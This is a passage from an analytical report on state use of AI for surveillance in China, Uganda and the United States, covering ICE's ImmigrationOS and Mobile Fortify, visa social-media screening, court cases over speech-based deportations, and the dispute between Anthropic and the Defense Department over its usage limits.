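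Software for minority languages has the clearest political purpose. Commercial models such as DeepSeek's don't handle Uyghur or Tibetan well enough for surveillance, because these languages have too few speakers to make the investment profitable. The Chinese government is therefore paying for models that can analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of better monitoring and controlling communication in those languages. Ordinary adoption doesn't explain this well, since companies had no commercial reason to build such models.

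Procurement documents and job advertisements are better evidence of what the government wants than of what its systems achieve. Ryan and colleagues also chose the areas they thought revealed the most about political control, so their report can't show what share of China's AI serves repression. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research.

### Facial recognition in Uganda

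Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), which summarises a Quartz article by Stephen Kafeero. The government was also considering connecting the system with the tax authority and the immigration department. Local organisations called for a ban, with little or no effect.

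Unlike a list of contracts, this account identifies the people the government was looking for. However, it is second-hand and several years old, and it omits how many people the system identified and what the police suspected them of. Officers would have a good reason to look for someone who had set fire to a shop during a protest, but not for someone who had only held a sign. Connecting the system to tax records would add to the danger, since officials could then punish a critic with a tax investigation and never mention the protest.

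### What makes surveillance repressive

The best way to judge whether a surveillance system is repressive is to ask whom it is meant to find. A search for a robbery suspect becomes repressive if the police extend it to everyone who attended a peaceful meeting. Targeting people for their group instead of their conduct can also be repressive. Feldstein quotes research on Indian police who used facial recognition in sweeps that often targeted poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. This is one of the few examples here with a possible link to the far right, since some scholars consider India's governing party far-right. But most Indian police forces answer to state governments, and other parties run some of those, so researchers would need to compare them with states the governing party runs before blaming its ideology.

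Legal limits matter because police can easily find new uses for a system they already have. A useful law specifies which crimes justify a search, who must approve it and how long the police can keep the results. Democracies have sometimes written such rules only after abusing their powers. American authorities used electronic surveillance against civil rights activists, protesters and Native American organisations before Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

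A legal limit also needs a court that can enforce it. An independent judge can refuse to authorise a search, or reject a case that depends on a doubtful match. This protection is weaker if the court relies on the government's software. Ryan and colleagues warn that AI recommendations on sentencing could make it harder for Chinese defence lawyers to appeal. A lawyer may have no reasoning to challenge if the judge followed a score that nobody can explain.

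People also need a remedy when a system harms them, such as release, compensation or the deletion of their data. To seek one, they have to know the system exists. Eduardo Ferreyra, of the Argentine civil rights group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, told Feldstein that governments avoid publishing their contracts for new surveillance technology. In Belgrade, where Huawei was supplying cameras for the main streets, campaigners put stickers on the camera poles to tell passers-by that they were under surveillance. Portland, Oregon, went further and banned facial recognition.

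These protections can disappear while the cameras stay in place. Feldstein's earlier research found a strong relationship between restrictions on political freedom and later abuse of surveillance technology. Anyone tracking what a government has bought therefore also needs to check its courts and laws regularly, because a system that was fairly harmless when the police installed it may become harmful under the next government.

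## Surveillance in the United States: contracts, court records and official documents

The United States is the most disputed case of an elected government finding new uses for surveillance systems it inherited. Critics of the Trump administration say it uses AI to find people and punish them for their opinions. The administration says it is enforcing immigration laws that Congress passed.

Most of the systems discussed here belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its agencies include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people; Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks travellers; and Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for green cards and citizenship. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).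 The article draws on the department's own AI inventory, which a White House memorandum of April 2025 required it to publish.

### ImmigrationOS

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, a $29.9 million contract to build the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. Under the contract wording in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, the system should streamline the "selection and apprehension" of immigrants based on ICE's priorities. It should also help to organise deportations and should record, in "near real-time" (quoted in Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens*, 2025), who has left the country voluntarily. ICE wanted a prototype by September 25. On that date it awarded Palantir a further contract to maintain the system, which ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE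 Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* described as already in use.

In outline, the system takes in government records about immigrants and produces information about whom to arrest first and how far each case has progressed. Officers then make the arrests. It is less clear how much of this involves AI. American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* points out that outsiders don't know which data or criteria will identify the "violent criminals" on ICE's priority list. The contract's stated aims would fit either an ordinary database that looks up convictions or AI surveillance that predicts who is dangerous from people's addresses and acquaintances. Such predictions would produce false alarms, as predictions about rare events do.

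ICE says its priorities are members of criminal gangs, violent criminals and people who have overstayed their visas. The last group is much broader than the other two, and Middle East Eye notes that overstaying is typically a civil offence, but none of the three groups is defined by its opinions. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* includes a leaked internal page about Palantir's work on locating people to deport, as one would expect from the contract.

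### Mobile Fortify

The role of AI is much better documented in Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE began using on May 20, 2025. According to the department's inventory entry, as reproduced by DHS AI Explorer, ICE only displays the results, while CBP owns and runs the AI models. CBP's supplier is NEC, the Japanese company that also sold facial-recognition cameras to Saudi Arabia. The app works as follows:

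1. An agent points a phone at someone's face or fingerprints.
2. CBP's software compares the image with stored records.
3. The app shows possible matches, with biographical details.
4. The agent decides whether to detain the person.

The details can include an immigration judge's decisions and any deportation order, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a group that gives legal support to immigrants. Leaked emails reported in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* show that CBP normally uses the underlying system to photograph people entering or leaving the country. One email told deportation officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

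Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports, from federal records, that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in ten billion comparisons, a rate invented for illustration, a search of all 1.2 billion images for someone who wasn't among them would still return a false match about 11% of the time. A real search may cover only some of the images, but a bigger database always gives someone who isn't in it more chances to be wrongly matched.

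How agents use a match therefore matters. The inventory uses the term "possible matches". EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, and its allies object that ICE lets agents treat a match as definitive, whereas CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. If they are right, an agent could trust the app over a citizen's identity documents. The department has defended the app as lawful and said that it sets a high threshold for a match.

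Bloomberg News also reports that agents have used the app on American protesters. Immigration law gives ICE no power to deport citizens, so an immigration check can't explain why agents would scan someone they already know is a citizen. They may have other lawful reasons, such as identifying someone who assaulted an officer. As in Uganda, it matters whom they scanned and why.

### Monitoring what people post

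Commercial monitoring software collects public posts, links them to accounts and lets an agency search them by name, place or phrase. Newer versions can also use AI to sort posts by subject or attitude. ICE's inventory shows that it also uses commercially available language models to review and categorise the tips it receives, according to FedScoop. These tips come from members of the public, so sorting them is quite different from searching millions of accounts for critics.

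The most serious allegation concerns "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that Axios reported in March 2025. Officials told Axios that AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and that the department would cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. In principle, the software flags posts and an official decides whether to revoke the visa. A model can easily misread a post that quotes Hamas to condemn it, so the accuracy of the decision depends heavily on whether the official reads the whole post. The officials' account is evidence of the department's plans, but not of how many later revocations began with AI.

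Hongo (2026), in *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online*, goes further and says the government created the programme to make millions of people hesitate before criticising the government online. Hongo writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that is suing over the surveillance, so this is one side's account of the motive.

Some of the government's demands for social media information are undisputed. Its lawyers say it requires certain visa applicants to make their profiles public and people applying for immigration benefits to list every account they have used in the past five years.

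### The professors' lawsuit

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over arrests and deportations of pro-Palestinian students and academics. After a nine-day trial that July, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled on September 30 that the administration had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In January 2026 the court ordered the administration to stop arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen members of the two associations for their pro-Palestinian advocacy. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* quotes the court's finding that two cabinet secretaries had acted "intentionally and in concert" to chill protected speech.

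The court's finding is strong evidence of an authoritarian aim, since it followed testimony from both sides, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. Peter Hatch, a senior Homeland Security intelligence official, testified that a team of analysts reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. The team then wrote reports on more than 100 people. A few dozen analysts can do this work with web browsers. Other offices may have used AI, but the policy the judge condemned did not depend on it.

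The government relies on the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the law allows the deportation of noncitizens whose presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. Both sides have appealed, and the appeals court will have to decide how far that power extends when the supposed harm comes from someone's speech. The written arguments are complete but no hearing date has been set, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* from the Knight Institute, which represents the professors.

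### The unions' lawsuit

In October 2025, three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers brought a case more directly about surveillance. They say the State Department and Homeland Security monitor noncitizens' posts for disfavoured opinions and threaten the immigration status of people who express them. EFF, which helps represent the unions, says members most often changed what they posted about the Trump administration. Some also avoided rallies, and one did not report unpaid wages. These are members' own accounts, collected by the unions that are suing, but this kind of fear is hard to document any other way.

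The government moved to dismiss the case. In the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), its lawyers made three main arguments:

- Immigration law sends challenges to deportation through a separate process, so this court has no jurisdiction.
- The unions have not identified any member whom the government has actually monitored or threatened.
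- The unions' own documents contradict their claim that the programme covers all visa holders, because the State Department added further categories in December 2025.

The second argument has a long history. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court decided that people could not sue merely because the existence of a surveillance programme made them afraid to speak. The rule keeps courts from deciding cases about imaginary injuries, but it also protects well-hidden programmes, because people who don't know whether the government is watching them can't prove that it is.

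On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's motion. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* records that he found the unions have the right to sue and the court has jurisdiction. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this a win for free speech, but the win is procedural. At this stage a judge mostly has to take the unions' allegations as true, so he has not decided whether the programme works as they describe or whether it uses AI at all.

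### Federal employees' messages

The evidence that the administration used AI to watch its own staff is weaker. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in workers' communications. The agency said it was considering AI to make its work more efficient but was not using it for personnel decisions with DOGE, which leaves open whether anyone was monitoring messages.

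The Reuters report relied on unnamed sources, not on a contract or a court filing. Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* describes a lawsuit over the alleged sharing of federal employees' personal information with DOGE staff. The suit is relevant to how freely data moved around the government, but it doesn't confirm that software was reading anyone's messages. Employers of all kinds scan staff email for leaks and viruses. Using the same software to search for disloyalty to the president would be a political use, and proving it would require the search terms.

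### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Both sides' positions are on record in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither enforce these terms technically nor see directly how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

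In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic with a brief describing how much data the department and other agencies collect. An agency may lawfully hold far more information than its analysts could read. A language model could read all of it and profile every person mentioned, without any change in the law.

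According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the department replied that law and military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns and that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Thayer (2026) makes the best case for this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but an army can't base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms.

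At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) writes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label is more typical for companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

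Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the department, with one judge dissenting |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment | Weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility |
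| What followed | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and was still waiting in November |

The California court doubted that the department feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and officials kept negotiating with it afterwards. Neither ruling requires the department to buy Claude. By June, the department had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

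The dispute doesn't show that the department was conducting or planning mass surveillance of Americans, because a buyer can reject a restriction on principle without wanting to do what it prohibits. The government's punishment of Anthropic is better evidence of an authoritarian aim than the contract terms are, because the court in California found that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. But the other ruling favored the government, so the courts have not settled whether its treatment of Anthropic was legal.

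### What earlier administrations did

Very little of this technology was new in January 2025.

| | Before January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's work for ICE | Built ICE's case-management system under a 2014 contract; the contract that ICE later extended for ImmigrationOS dates from Biden's presidency | Setting priorities for arrests, tracking people who leave |
| CBP's face matching | Mainly at airports and borders | ICE agents use it on the street, including on protesters |
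| Social media | The FBI looked for a monitoring tool in 2012 and hired an analysis company in 2016; most visa applicants have had to list their accounts since 2019 | Some applicants must make their profiles public; a court found that officials targeted pro-Palestinian speech |
| Claude in defence | In use from 2024, with limits on surveillance | The department demanded "all lawful uses" and cancelled its contracts when Anthropic refused |

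Political monitoring also predates the current administration. Public records obtained in 2015, during Obama's presidency, showed that law enforcement agencies had tracked the social media activity of Black Lives Matter activists, according to Courthouse News.

The scale of surveillance has grown, but only partial figures are available. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago alleged that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. ICE didn't previously have the app, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Contract values are also a poor measure of scale, because a cheap program can affect a great many people. The $29.9 million for ImmigrationOS, for example, is small for a federal computer system.

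The change in how agencies connect their data may matter more. Fortune (2025) reports that Palantir now works for USCIS as well as ICE. The two contracts make it easier for the agencies to merge their files, though they don't prove that this has happened. An immigrant who gives USCIS details of a marriage may reasonably wonder whether ICE will see them. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that the Justice Department also collected states' voter records to check them against immigration databases, until a federal judge struck the policy down. This could be done without AI, by a program that matches names on two lists, and a false match could have kept a citizen from voting.

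Oversight has strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. The administration still publishes AI inventories, and journalists used one to confirm for the first time who supplied Mobile Fortify's software. Judges have ruled against the government in cases about deportations, voter records and Anthropic. Congress has not passed a law on how ICE may use facial recognition. Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to ban ICE and CBP from using it, according to Biometric Update, but Republicans controlled both houses throughout 2026.

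### Whether this is ordinary enforcement

One can argue that this surveillance is ordinary law enforcement. Congress long ago authorized the government to deport people who overstay their visas or enter illegally, and presidents of both parties have done so in large numbers. Voters elected Trump after he promised more deportations. An agency with millions of case files would want software to sort them whoever was president, just as a campaign with millions of voters does. Facial recognition may also spare some people a night in detention while officers identify them. On this view, opponents of the policy are blaming the tools for a decision that voters made.

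This argument is convincing for most of what the ImmigrationOS contract describes. Nativists may be keener on mass deportation than others, but a Democratic administration signed the contract that ICE later extended. The argument is much less convincing for the students. Permission to deport people who overstay their visas doesn't extend to canceling visas because of the holders' opinions, and the Massachusetts court found that officials had deliberately targeted people for their opinions. The argument also doesn't explain why ICE agents need to identify Americans at a protest who aren't suspected of a crime.

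The opposing case is that these practices should be considered together. A government that has deported students for their views, scanned protesters' faces and punished a company for criticism gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet, even if each programme's stated purpose is lawful. Noncitizens have the most to lose because officials can revoke their right to stay without a conviction. The unions' members describe this kind of caution. Silencing critics in this way would be an authoritarian practice in Glasius's sense.

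That case is weakest on the role of AI. The evidence that people were punished for their opinions comes mainly from the professors' trial, which concerned analysts working from a list of names. Mobile Fortify is the best evidence of AI use, but its known purpose is mostly immigration enforcement. "Catch and Revoke" would connect the two if the government used AI to choose whose visas to cancel, but so far that claim depends on what officials told a reporter before the programme had produced results.

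The unions' lawsuit can now proceed and could supply the missing evidence. If the judge orders the government to hand over its records, they may show which software the departments used, what it searched for and how often an official overruled it. Evidence that it searched for threats of violence would support the government's account. If it searched for criticism of Israel or of Trump, the records would support the unions' account and be the first documentary proof that the administration used AI to find people by their opinions.
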